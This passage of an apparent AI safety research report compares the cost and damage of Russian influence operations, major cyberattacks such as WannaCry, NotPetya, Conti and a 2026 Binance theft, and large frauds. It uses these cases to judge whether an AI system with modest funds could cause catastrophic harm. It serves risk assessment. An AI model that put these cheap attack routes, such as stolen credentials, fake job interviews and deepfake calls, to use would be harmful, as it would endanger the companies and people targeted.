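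If the lower estimate is about right, Russia spent between $20 and $35 a year per resident of Moldova. Project Lakhta's whole budget was about 4 cents a year per resident of the United States. Matching the Moldovan spending per resident in a country the size of the United States would take between $7 billion and $11 billion a year. The Kremlin has been willing to spend far more at home than abroad. Morozova found a planned budget of up to €631 million for an "information war" on Russia's own population.

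It is unclear whether the money spent in Moldova failed, because the referendum might have passed easily without it. Paying voters directly depends on resources much more than running fake accounts does, since the cost rises with every additional voter and someone has to deliver the money.

### Measuring how far an operation spreads

Operators exaggerate their numbers, so researchers need an independent measure of reach. Ben Nimmo, who has investigated influence operations for several companies, proposed one in *The Breakout Scale*, which the Brookings Institution published in 2020. It is based on whether a story has spread beyond the accounts that planted it, not on views or clicks.

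| Category | What has happened |
|---|---|
| 1 | The posts stay within one community on one platform |
| 2 | The posts spread to other communities on one platform, or appear on several platforms without spreading |
| 3 | The posts spread to new communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream news media repeat the story |
| 5 | A celebrity, politician or other prominent person repeats it |
| 6 | The operation leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

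The scale is useful early on, when nobody knows what the effects will be. An investigator can compare a dozen new operations and give most attention to those moving up the scale. An operation that bought a million fake views would stay in category 1 if no real community took up the story.

Most of the Social Design Agency's advertisements probably belong near the bottom of the scale, but some of its other work ranks much higher. In September 2023 an official boasted at a company meeting that its new team had invented a story about child abductions and that Americans had published it. Laine and Morozova link this story to false reports about the organs of Ukrainian children, which some US politicians repeated. If that link is right, the story belongs in category 5.

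Physical stunts have gotten news coverage for even less money. In September 2025 six people spent a few days in and around Paris and left pigs' heads outside nine mosques and cultural centers. Laine and colleagues found an internal report on the operation that ended with a long list of news articles about it. A Serbian court later convicted three of the men involved. Unlike online work, the operation needed people who could travel to Paris and were willing to risk arrest.

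A high category does not mean that anyone changed their mind. A politician and her followers may repeat a false story because they already believed something like it. To measure persuasion, researchers have to know what particular people saw and what they thought before and after seeing it.

### Did Project Lakhta change anyone's vote?

The most careful test of this kind is *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023). The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times between April 2016 and just before the election, and asked them afterwards whether and how they had voted. The researchers then collected all 1.2 billion posts that the accounts these people followed had made in the eight months before the election. Twitter had published a list of accounts it attributed to the Internet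 Research Agency, so the researchers could count how many of the agency's posts had appeared in each person's feed.

The researchers could not tell which posts people actually read. "Exposure" here means that a post was there to be seen, usually because somebody the person followed had shared it.

About 63% of the respondents had at least one of the agency's posts in their feeds, which would be 32 million people if the sample was typical of American Twitter users. But 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposure, and 10% accounted for 98%. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many of the posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents, so the agency was mostly reaching people who already favored Donald Trump.

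Posts from politicians and news media also far outnumbered the Russian posts. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, 35 from American politicians and 106 from national news media. The median respondent's feed contained none from the Russian accounts.

Eady and colleagues compared each person's views in April and October, and checked whether people with more exposure had changed more. This removes the influence of anything about a person that stays the same, such as upbringing. They asked about ideology and eight issues, including a border wall and tariffs on China, and about how far apart the candidates seemed (perceived polarization). The estimated relationship with exposure averaged about 0.05 standard deviations for people's own positions and 0.06 for perceived polarization, both close to zero. For 17 of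 the 18 outcomes, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, which is usually considered small.

They also estimated how the whole sample would have voted if nobody had been exposed. Their central estimate is that exposure lowered Trump's support by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78 points.

Even the top of that interval, a gain of 0.78 points, was probably too small to decide the election. Hillary Clinton would have needed to win Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and the largest of Trump's margins in those states was 0.77 points, in Wisconsin. The interval applies only to Twitter users, who were about 21% of American adults, so a gain of 0.78 points among them would be about 0.16 points in the whole electorate. That would move the margin by about 0.33 points, because a voter who switches candidates changes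 it by two votes. This calculation assumes that Twitter users in Wisconsin were like those elsewhere and were as likely to vote as other people.

The study did not assign exposure to the posts at random, so people who saw more of them may have differed in ways that hid an effect. It covers only Twitter, while Facebook estimated that Russian content could have reached 126 million of its users over two years. It also leaves out the theft and publication of Democratic Party emails, a separate Russian operation that may have mattered more. The US government has not claimed that the agency changed the election result either, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies for Scheme*, which announced the charges, states that the indictment contains no such allegation.

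Earlier research would also predict a near-zero effect. Eady and colleagues cite experiments on ordinary campaign advertising, in which professionals with far more money and no need to hide moved votes by about 0.7 percentage points or less. It would be surprising if a covert foreign campaign that reached mainly people who already agreed with it had a larger effect.

They do suggest that the operation's largest effect may have been to convince people that it had worked. Americans argued for years about whether Russia had decided the election, and this may have weakened their trust in elections generally.

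### Romania's annulled election

Romania has since had a much stronger reaction of this kind. On November 24, 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put in single digits, came first in the opening round of the presidential election with about 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. On December 4 the president declassified intelligence documents that described a coordinated TikTok campaign for Georgescu and compared it to Russian operations elsewhere. Two days later the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

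The main sum in those documents is small, at $381,000. They allege that a Romanian TikTok user, whom they identify as Bogdan Peșchir, paid it in a month to accounts promoting Georgescu. The documents did not trace the money to Russia.

In December 2024 the Romanian news site Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced one of the influencer campaigns that helped Georgescu to the National Liberal Party, which was in government and had its own candidate. The party had paid an agency for videos about the qualities of a good president, and commenters used them to promote Georgescu. The party said it had never meant to help him. If this is right, one of Georgescu's opponents paid for some of his publicity by mistake, and whoever took advantage of it spent almost nothing.

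Romanian prosecutors have continued to allege Russian interference. They detained Peșchir in March 2025 on suspicion of corrupting voters. In September 2025 they charged Georgescu over an alleged plan to seize power after the annulment, and described a Russian online campaign that had prepared the ground. Even if these accusations were proved, they would not show how many votes the campaign won. Georgescu was popular with voters who disliked all the main parties, and TikTok's recommendations may have spread his videos without much help. Estimating the campaign's effect would require data like Eady and colleagues had, on what individual voters saw and how their views changed.

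A court canceled a national election partly because of a campaign whose documented cost was well under $1 million, and the country had to vote again in May 2025. The campaign is in category 6 on Nimmo's scale. How much damage a cheap operation does depends partly on how the authorities respond. The Venice Commission, a group of constitutional lawyers that advises the Council of Europe, warned in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections based on classified intelligence alone.

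### Would more money have bought more influence?

Two interpretations of these cases are common. The German Marshall Fund's *Target USA* called Project Lakhta "low-cost, high-reward", because $12.2 million was a trivial sum for a government and the operation had engaged with millions of Americans. The other view is that the money paid for many posts that persuaded hardly anyone.

| Operation | Money | People | What followed | Confidence in the sum |
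|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Lakhta, 2016 and 2017 | About $12 million a year | Hundreds, over 80 of them on the US | Wide exposure, no detectable effect on votes through Twitter, years of dispute | Moderate |
| Social Design Agency's Facebook advertising, 2022 to 2024 | At least $455,000 | 49 or more in the whole company | Clicks and press coverage, no proven effect on opinion | Moderate |
| Promotion of a Georgian party | Over $10 million | Unknown | The party never won more than about 5% | Moderate |
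| Moldova, per year | $50 million to $80 million or more | Unknown | Pro-European victories in 2024 and 2025 | Low |
| TikTok payments in Romania | $381,000 in one month | One alleged payer and many influencers | A surprise first place, then annulment | Low |

Across the five cases, damage did not rise with spending. The cheapest operation preceded the most serious political event, and the most expensive preceded two defeats. Five cases cannot establish a pattern, particularly since researchers chose them because they were famous or their documents had leaked. But they give little support to the idea that influence operations fail for lack of money.

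The second view has stronger evidence about direct persuasion. Eady and colleagues measured it, while the German Marshall Fund relied on the number of people reached, and the operators' own success stories are weak evidence. The first view is more convincing about indirect effects, such as a loss of trust in elections or an annulled vote, but these are harder to measure and an attacker cannot count on them. The harm from influence operations may therefore be heavy-tailed, like that from other attacks, with rare disasters when an election is close or a court intervenes. Changing the votes of fewer than one in a hundred voters would have reversed the result of Moldova's referendum.

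How a safety case treats influence operations depends on whether the developer counts a corrupted election as an unacceptable outcome. No influence operation described here has clearly reached the thresholds in California's SB 53 or OpenAI's frameworks, so a developer who uses one of those thresholds could set most influence operations aside. A developer who counts the annulment of a national election as unacceptable could not rely on a resource claim, because many individuals, and perhaps an AI system that can earn money, could raise a few hundred thousand dollars.

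Labor made Project Lakhta expensive, and most of it was writing, which AI can now do. An attacker could probably match the agency's output without a payroll, for much less than $12 million. The attacker would still have to get people to notice the posts and believe them, and the Social Design Agency's spending did not reliably achieve either.

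## What did the most damaging cyber operations cost to mount?

A cyberattack can stop a factory or empty an account without having to persuade anyone. Victims usually know roughly what they lost, but the attackers' costs are harder to establish. Conti is the only attacker described here whose internal records are known to have leaked on a large scale. For the others, the best available method is to estimate how many people worked on the attack, for how long and at what pay.

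### Five levels of attacker

In 2024 the American research organization RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how to prevent the theft of advanced AI models. It sorts attacks into five levels by the resources behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scale to the theft of AI research secrets.

| Level | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What the attacker already has |
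|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyist | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| 2 | Professional hacker working alone | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| 3 | Well-known criminal group | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure |
| 4 | Leading state-sponsored group | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and other state resources |
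| 5 | One of the most capable states, on a top priority | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of published work | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access developed over decades |

Level 3 also includes disloyal employees, who have less money and expertise than a criminal group but start inside the target.

The budgets are about what it would cost to pay the people. At level 4, the $10 million budget would pay 100 people $100,000 each for a year. At level 3, if "several months" means six, ten people do five person-years of work, and the budget is up to $200,000 per person-year. Labor could therefore use up the whole budget, and anything that did the same work for less money would lower the amount needed.

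The table's last column matters as much as the budget. RAND warns that a state's marginal cost for one more attack is much lower than the full cost of developing the capability. A newcomer with $10 million would lack a level 4 group's infrastructure and legal protection, and could not simply buy the protection.

The levels describe effort, and some targets require very little of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts to rate how feasible various ways of stealing secrets were for attackers at each level. The experts considered several feasible even for amateurs, including using exposed passwords and deceiving staff. These methods succeed mainly because defenders make mistakes.

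Two further figures allow an estimate of what North Korean labor costs, which matters for two of the largest cases. RAND repeats an allegation that North Korea spends about $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. The Straits Times' *Five things to know about North Korea's TraderTraitor hackers* (2026) cites a South Korean intelligence estimate that North Korea's cyber force has 8,400 people. Dividing the spending by the number of people gives about $48,000 to $95,000 per person per year, including equipment and overheads. This is a rough estimate because outsiders cannot check either figure.

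### WannaCry and NotPetya

WannaCry was ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and it spread by itself from one computer to the next. It appeared on May 12, 2017, and disrupted hundreds of thousands of computers in more than 150 countries, according to *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist* (Sabin, 2026). The risk-modeling company Cyence put the losses at about $4 billion, and other estimates go up to $8 billion. The British government estimated that the attack cost the National Health Service £92 million and led to about 19,000 canceled appointments.

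The WannaCry attackers collected only about $140,000 in ransoms, so the attack failed as a business. It caused tens of thousands of times that amount in damage.

WannaCry's makers got its most valuable component for free. This was EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows that the US National Security Agency had developed for its own spying. The flaw was at first a zero-day, meaning one that the software's maker has not yet discovered or fixed. Microsoft fixed it in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April. Four weeks later, WannaCry used the exploit to spread through the many computers whose owners had not installed the fix.

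The United States blames North Korea for WannaCry. In 2018 American prosecutors charged one programmer, Park Jin Hyok, and alleged that he had worked with others, but did not say how many. One person working for the four weeks after the leak would have cost at most about $8,000 at the North Korean rate. A full level 3 operation would have cost up to $1 million. With damage of $4 billion to $8 billion, each dollar spent caused between $4,000 and $1 million of damage.

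An attacker without the leaked exploit would have had to develop or buy one. Zerodium, which buys exploits, once advertised up to $1 million for a way into Windows that required no action by the user. Adding that to the level 3 budget lowers the ratio of damage to cost to about 2,000. The leak therefore saved the attackers a lot of money relative to their own spending, but an exploit bought at full price would still have cost very little compared with the damage. Finding someone willing to sell would probably have been a greater obstacle than the price.

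Luck also limited the damage from WannaCry. Within hours, Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that the program checked for a web address that nobody owned. He registered it for $10.69, which unexpectedly stopped most copies from spreading. Nobody knows how much damage WannaCry would have done otherwise.

NotPetya followed six weeks later, on June 27, 2017. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their files back. The United States and Britain blame Russian military intelligence, which was attacking Ukraine. The attackers gained access to Ukrainian businesses by breaking into the maker of an accounting program that many of them used. They too used EternalBlue, along with a password-stealing tool based on one a French programmer had published for free.

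The usual damage estimate is $10 billion, a White House figure that the journalist Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in 2018. The company losses he listed cover less than a quarter of that:

| Company | Reported loss |
|---|---|
| Merck | $870 million |
| FedEx | $400 million |
| Saint-Gobain | $384 million |
| Maersk | $300 million |
| Mondelez | $188 million |
| Reckitt Benckiser | $129 million |
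| Total | About $2.3 billion |

The other $7.7 billion is an estimate of what everyone else lost. Thousands of smaller victims never published a figure, so the estimate may be right, but $2.3 billion is the safer minimum.

In 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian officers over NotPetya and several other attacks. Six people working on NotPetya for a year at $50,000 each would have cost $300,000, while a full level 4 budget would have been $10 million. On these assumptions, the damage was between 230 and 33,000 times the cost. It is unclear whether the attackers wanted the program to spread beyond Ukraine or did not care. Much of the damage came from its reaching multinational companies through their Ukrainian offices, and the attackers could not have planned exactly where it would go. The shipping company Maersk might have lost far more if a power cut had not disconnected its office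 in Ghana, preserving the only surviving copy of records it needed to rebuild its network.

### What Conti spent

WannaCry and NotPetya were single events. Conti ran ransomware attacks continuously from 2020 until 2022, when someone leaked its chats after it declared support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

The journalist Brian Krebs read the chats and found that the number of salaried workers varied between 65 and just over 100. Cyberint, a security company, put total membership at around 350, presumably because it also counted people who worked for a share of the ransoms. Most salaried workers earned between $1,000 and $2,000 a month. If 100 workers each earned $2,000 a month, wages would come to about $2.4 million a year.

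BreachQuest, another security company, estimated that Conti had spent about $6 million in a year on salaries, tools and services. At that rate, it would have spent $12 million over two years, well below the $31.2 million of spending that Gray and colleagues found in the chats. The higher figure probably includes bonuses and shares of ransoms, which are closer to profit-sharing than to operating costs. A reasonable range for Conti's two-year costs is therefore $12 million to $31 million.

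Gray and colleagues traced $77.9 million of Conti's income. The FBI estimated that by January 2022 Conti had attacked more than 1,000 victims, who had paid it more than $150 million. Dividing Conti's costs by 1,000 gives $12,000 to $31,000 per victim. RAND had groups like Conti in mind for level 3, but Conti spent far less per victim than a level 3 budget because its staff worked on many victims at once.

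Ransoms understate the damage, since victims also lose business and have to rebuild their systems. In a 2021 survey by the security company Sophos, organizations hit by ransomware reported an average total cost of $1.85 million. If Conti's victims were typical, they lost about $1.85 billion in total. The ratio of damage to cost for the whole organization then ranges from 2.5 (counting only the ransoms that Gray and colleagues traced and using the higher estimate of Conti's costs) to about 150 (using the survey average and the lower estimate).

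A single attack could give a misleading ratio of damage to cost. In May 2021 Conti disabled the computers of Ireland's Health Service Executive, which runs the public hospitals. The Irish authorities refused to pay the $20 million Conti demanded, and Conti gave them the key to unlock the files anyway. Conti earned nothing from the attack, but it cost the health service at least €80 million. If the attack cost $31,000 to mount, the damage was nearly 3,000 times that.

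Conti bought most of its inputs with wages and subscriptions. It started with Ryuk's leftover money, so it never had to raise capital. Someone copying Conti from nothing would have needed enough money to pay staff until the first ransoms came in. At $6 million a year, three months would cost $1.5 million.

### One login or one phone call

Attackers can use ransomware without employing 100 people, because many groups that develop it lend it to outside hackers, called affiliates, and take a share of any ransom. An affiliate pays nothing for the software unless the attack succeeds.

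An affiliate of the ransomware group ALPHV carried out the most expensive attack on American healthcare by targeting Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth Group subsidiary that processes medical claims and handles the records of about one in three American patients. Andrew Witty, then UnitedHealth's chief executive, told Congress that the intruder used a stolen password in February 2024 to log in to a system without multi-factor authentication. The ransomware started locking files nine days later. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom and put the total cost of the attack for 2024 at about $3.1 billion.

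That sum excludes what other organizations lost while they could not submit claims. In an American Hospital Association survey the following month, 94% of hospitals reported financial harm and 74% reported effects on patient care. The affiliate complained online that ALPHV had kept the entire ransom, so it may have earned nothing.

Nobody has published what the affiliate spent. The operation could have been anywhere from level 2, at $10,000, to level 3, at $1 million, so the ratio of damage to cost is between 3,100 and 310,000. The affiliate used a stolen password and borrowed ransomware. The attacker was lucky that the login had no second check, but someone who tries enough companies will eventually find one like this.

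In April 2025 hackers attacked the British retailers Marks and Spencer and the Co-op. Marks and Spencer's chairman, Archie Norman, told members of Parliament that the intruders had got in by impersonating someone. The company stopped taking online orders for about six weeks and expected to lose around £300 million in profit before insurance. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent British body that assesses large cyber incidents, estimated the total cost of the two attacks at £270 million to £440 million, or about $360 million to $590 million.

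In July 2025 British police arrested four people, aged 17 to 20, on suspicion of involvement in these attacks. The arrests don't prove guilt, and others may have helped, but if the police were right, the group responsible was very small and young. Assuming the same costs as for Change Healthcare, the damage was between 360 and 59,000 times what the attacks cost to mount.

A much larger loss followed at Jaguar Land Rover, which stopped making cars for about five weeks from the start of September 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated the cost to Britain at £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion ($2.1 billion to $2.8 billion). The loss was spread over about 5,000 organizations, with more than half falling on the company and the rest on suppliers, dealers and other businesses. The company's accounts for the quarter show only £196 million of direct costs from the attack,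 because they record the lost sales separately and exclude other firms' losses.

Jaguar Land Rover did not explain at the time how the intruders got in. Hackers linked to the retail attacks claimed responsibility, so the intruders probably used stolen credentials or deceived staff, though the claim does not confirm this. If the attack cost between $10,000 and $1 million, each dollar spent caused between $2,100 and $280,000 of damage. Much of the damage arose because suppliers deliver parts just before the factory needs them, so a stoppage at one company quickly spreads to hundreds.

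### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, but North Korea denies the accusation. Binance published an account of the preparations within a week, so at least the time they took is fairly well documented.

According to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), the attack began in June, when an employee on the team that manages Binance's wallets downloaded a tampered program. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned who worked on the team. In September a job-hunting engineer had interviews with a fake company, including a video meeting with its supposed chief executive, and downloaded malicious files. On October 20 the hackers used that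 engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to reach the wallet team, and the theft followed nine days later.

That makes about five months from first contact to theft. Sabin reports that the investigation company TRM Labs found that preparations began only 36 hours before the theft. That finding came out before Binance's account and probably describes only the final steps, which investigators could see in public transaction records.

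The hackers automated much of the work that looks most laborious. The investigation company Chainalysis told Sabin that the withdrawals were too many and too fast for people to have approved individually. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) describes how the hackers also automated the laundering. Within days they had made about 40,000 transactions through 12,000 wallets, moving money to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Tom Robinson of Elliptic, which traces cryptocurrency, thought this was ordinary automation supervised by people, not the work of an AI agent.

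The interviews still required people, and someone had to play the chief executive. Michael Barnhart, who studies North Korean hackers at the security company DTEX, says in The Straits Times' *North Korean hackers linked to crypto thefts among world's best, experts say* (2026) that TraderTraitor's staff include some of the regime's most experienced operators. But no published account says how many people were involved, how much of their time the operation took, or how many engineers at other companies were interviewed in similar attempts that failed. North Korea's cyber force has 8,400 people, but that figure doesn't show how many took part in the Binance theft.

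The cost can still be estimated as a range. Ten people working for five months would have cost $200,000 to $400,000 at the North Korean rate, and 100 people would have cost $2 million to $4 million. The operation was therefore probably at level 3 or level 4.

The damage is also uncertain, because Binance and its partners froze a large part of the money. In its *Security Incident Update* of October 30, Binance put the frozen amount at about $3 billion and promised to cover customers' losses. Its later report reduced the figure to about $2.85 billion. Freezing the money did not return it to Binance, and The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) describes the return of $28 million in early December as the first major recovery. If Binance recovers everything that was frozen, it will have lost about $3.5 billion. The ratio ranges from 860, with the smaller loss and the largest team, to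 32,000, with the full loss and the smallest team.

North Korea will end up with less than the thieves took. Barnhart told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen funds to Chinese money launderers in return for a lump sum or a percentage, and the launderers then bear the risk that the funds will be frozen. Laundering the money this way is expensive, but like an affiliate's share of a ransom, it requires no money in advance.

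The hackers bought or made the fake company, the malicious programs and the advertisement that delivered the first program, and they stole the credentials. They were lucky that an engineer with a useful computer wanted a new job, but they had long been looking for such an opportunity. Binance blocked 57 other suspected North Korean threats in 2026 alone. Fortune (2026) reports that North Korea's previous record theft, $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025, also began with one developer's laptop and stolen credentials.

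### Counting the attacks that earned little

The ratios of damage to cost for single attacks all come from famous successes, so they overstate what an attacker could expect. Conti's records allow a comparison of costs and damage for a whole organization, and North Korea's thefts allow a rougher one.

The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* attributes 79 cryptocurrency thefts in 2025 to North Korea, totaling $2.06 billion. Bybit accounts for about 70% of that, and the other 78 thefts averaged less than $8 million. If North Korea spent $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations that year, it stole between $2.60 and $5.20 for every dollar it spent. In 2026 the thefts from Binance, Bitget and KelpDAO alone came to about $7 billion, which would raise the return to between $9 and $17 per dollar at the same level of spending. These figures understate the return on theft, because the same budget also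 pays for spying and sabotage.

| Case | Damage | Estimated cost | Damage per dollar spent | Important input the attackers did not buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | $4 billion to $8 billion | $8,000 to $1 million | 4,000 to 1 million | An exploit developed by the US government |
| NotPetya | $2.3 billion to $10 billion | $300,000 to $10 million | 230 to 33,000 | The same exploit |
| Change Healthcare | $3.1 billion | $10,000 to $1 million | 3,100 to 310,000 | A stolen password |
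| Marks and Spencer and the Co-op | $360 million to $590 million | $10,000 to $1 million | 360 to 59,000 | The trust of someone they deceived |
| Jaguar Land Rover | $2.1 billion to $2.8 billion | $10,000 to $1 million | 2,100 to 280,000 | Unknown |
| Binance | $3.5 billion to $6.3 billion | $200,000 to $4 million | 860 to 32,000 | Engineers' credentials |
| Conti, all attacks | $78 million to $1.85 billion | $12 million to $31 million | 2.5 to 150 | Ryuk's starting funds |
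| North Korean cryptocurrency theft, 2025 | $2.06 billion | $400 million to $800 million | 2.6 to 5.2 | Stolen credentials, at Bybit |

Confidence is moderate in the damage figures for most of these cases, but low in every cost figure except Conti's, because the others rest on assumed team sizes. The conclusion that single attacks can be very cheap does not require exact cost figures. If every cost estimate for a single attack were ten times too low, the smallest ratio of damage to cost would still be 23.

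The two organizations have much lower ratios because their costs include all the attempts that failed or earned little. Those ratios are closer to what a new attacker should expect, so a person or an AI system with $10,000 would probably cause no large loss. But the total sums are still modest. Conti attacked 1,000 victims for at most $31 million, with about 100 salaried staff by Krebs's count.

The sample leaves out most state cyber operations. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Those attacks are probably more expensive than the ones in the sample, since their targets are better defended and the attackers want to stay hidden. But an attacker who only wants to cause a large financial loss can choose an easier target.

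What these attacks imply for a safety case depends heavily on the threshold for harm. Five of the six single attacks caused more than $1 billion in losses, the threshold in California's SB 53, although a court might not count all the lost business as property damage or loss. Probably none of them cost more than $10 million, and three may have cost less than $1 million even on the highest estimate that seems reasonable. A developer who uses California's threshold therefore cannot safely assume that a system with a few hundred thousand dollars has too little money to cause a catastrophe by hacking. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets its threshold at hundreds of billions of dollars, and NotPetya, the most damaging attack here, caused at most $10 billion in losses. These cases do not show whether a larger budget could have closed that gap. NotPetya's spread depended on how many companies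 ran the same unpatched software and had offices in Ukraine, and the attackers could not have increased either by spending more.

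## How many people and how much money does large-scale fraud take?

A fraudster who can persuade someone to send money does not need to break into anything. Most of the work is writing to people and gaining their trust. Some frauds use thousands of workers for this, while others have taken as much as $120 million with a few forged documents.

### The scam compounds of Southeast Asia

The frauds that use the most labor run from walled compounds, mainly in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos. Workers contact people online, befriend them over days, weeks or months, and persuade them to pay into investments that do not exist. The criminals call this "pig butchering".

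At least 300,000 people from 66 countries work in these operations, according to *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR). Recruiters deceived most of them about the job or the conditions. Some compounds hold thousands of people behind high walls and under armed guard, and survivors have described torture. The workers are therefore victims too, but loss estimates count only the money taken from the people they contact.

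The newest estimate of losses, from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), is that scams took between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025 across East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand (Koroleva, 2026, *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy*). Dividing this by 300,000 workers gives $294,000 to $380,000 each, but the losses and the worker count don't cover the same scams. UNODC counted losses by where the victims live, so its total presumably includes scams run from elsewhere. The total also leaves out Americans, who lost at least $10 billion to scams based in Southeast Asia in 2024, according to a US Treasury estimate reported by SecurityWeek.

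Another widely quoted figure is $64 billion a year worldwide. It comes from USIP's *Transnational Crime in Southeast Asia* (2024), a study by the United States Institute of Peace, which calculated it as follows:

500,000 scammers × $350 a day × 365 days ≈ $63.9 billion

This implies a loss of about $128,000 per worker per year, but USIP assumed that figure at the start. The number of scammers is also uncertain. Chinese sources estimated that more than a million people worked in online gambling in Southeast Asia before the COVID-19 pandemic, and USIP assumed that at least half of them had moved into scams.

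The $64 billion estimate assumes 500,000 workers, so dividing it by the UN's 300,000, which gives $213,000 each, overstates the amount per worker. OHCHR cites USIP for the UN figure, and USIP's estimates for Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos add up to 305,000, so the UN figure probably leaves out scammers in other countries.

| Estimate | Money per year | Workers | Money per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| USIP, worldwide | $63.9 billion | 500,000 | $128,000 |
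| USIP, Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos | $39 billion | 305,000 | $128,000 |
| New Lines Institute, Myanmar, Cambodia, Laos and the Philippines | $50 billion to $75 billion | At least 300,000 | Up to $167,000 to $250,000 |

The third estimate is from the New Lines Institute (2026), an American think tank. A reasonable range is therefore $128,000 to $250,000 per worker per year, though confidence in this range is low. The low end is several times what most office workers earn, although each scammer works with only a keyboard, a phone and a script.

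### The Prince Group

In October 2025, US prosecutors unsealed charges against Chen Zhi, chairman of the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate with businesses in property and banking. The Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Chen Zhi* (2025), alleges that the group secretly built and ran at least ten scam compounds and took billions of dollars from victims. Cambodia has since arrested and deported Chen, according to OHCHR.

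The equipment was cheap. Chen's documents described two facilities with 1,250 phones controlling 76,000 accounts on a social media platform, or about 61 accounts per phone. WhatsApp accounts had the highest average price of any platform in the Cambridge researchers' data, at $1.02 each. At that price, 76,000 accounts would cost about $78,000. Phones at $100 each would add $125,000, bringing the total to about $200,000. If each worker took $350 a day from victims, as USIP assumes, 20 workers would take that much in a month. It is unclear from the indictment whether the figures cover both facilities together or each one separately. If they cover each one, the total would be about $400,000, which the same 20 workers would take in about two months.

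Buildings cost much more. USIP describes a $260 million construction contract for the first phase of Shwe Kokko, a new town in Myanmar that became a major scam center and had no stated connection to the Prince Group. That is a large sum for a new criminal group, but 10,000 workers who each brought in $350 a day would take in the same amount in about 75 days.

Protection from the police may be the hardest input to obtain. Chen allegedly kept a ledger of hundreds of millions of dollars reimbursed to associates for bribes and luxury purchases, including a yacht worth more than $3 million for a foreign official. Compounds depend heavily on such protection, and at Shwe Kokko, who was in power mattered more than money or workers. Myanmar's elected government forced the project to close by December 2020, with help from Thailand, which cut off the compound's electricity and internet. It reopened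 immediately after the military coup of February 2021.

The indictment also allows a rough check on the estimate of $350 a day per worker. One of Chen's associates boasted that in 2018 the Prince Group had earned more than $30 million a day from pig butchering and related illegal activities. At $350 per worker, earning $30 million a day would take about 86,000 workers, almost as many as USIP estimated for all of Cambodia five years later. The associate may have exaggerated, or gambling may have brought in much of the money. Otherwise, workers must have taken in far more than $350 a day.

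Prosecutors also seized about 127,271 bitcoin, worth about $15 billion according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds*. That value is a poor measure of what victims lost, because Chen had acquired the coins by about 2020, when they were worth far less, and some may have come from the group's bitcoin mining.

A Brooklyn network that allegedly laundered money for one of the compounds provides a better measure. It moved more than $18 million from over 250 victims between May 2021 and August 2022, or about $72,000 per victim.

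### Forged invoices and a fake video call

Evaldas Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian, took a similar sum with almost none of this. Between 2013 and 2015 he stole more than $120 million from two American companies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison For Theft*. CyberScoop identifies the companies as Facebook, which lost $99 million, and Google, which lost $23 million.

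Both companies bought computer hardware from a large Asian manufacturer. Rimasauskas registered a company in Latvia under the manufacturer's name and opened bank accounts for it. The two companies then received emails that appeared to come from the manufacturer, with instructions to pay what they owed into those accounts. He also arranged for the banks to receive forged invoices, contracts and letters to explain the large transfers.

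Prosecutors did not say who wrote the emails, so Rimasauskas may have had help. Even if ten people had worked on the fraud for two years at $50,000 a year each, it would have cost $1 million, and the victims would have lost $120 for each dollar spent. Google and Facebook executives said they had recovered most of the money, according to Computing's *US court jails scammer who fleeced Facebook and Google out of $120m*. The court ordered Rimasauskas to pay $26.5 million in restitution. If that was the amount still missing, the lasting loss would be about $26 for each dollar spent.

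In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call with what looked like the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues. They were deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people. The employee sent the fraudsters about $25 million in 15 transfers. Nobody has published what the fraudsters spent, but if it was $1 million, which seems like a high estimate, they stole about 25 times that.

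Both frauds depended on finding a company that routinely sends out millions of dollars and an employee able to release the money. The amount Facebook owed its supplier limited what could be stolen, and a larger budget would not have raised that limit. Rimasauskas's $120 million was roughly what 310 compound workers would bring in over three years under USIP's assumption, but he could not have repeated the fraud a hundred times, because few companies make such large payments to one supplier.

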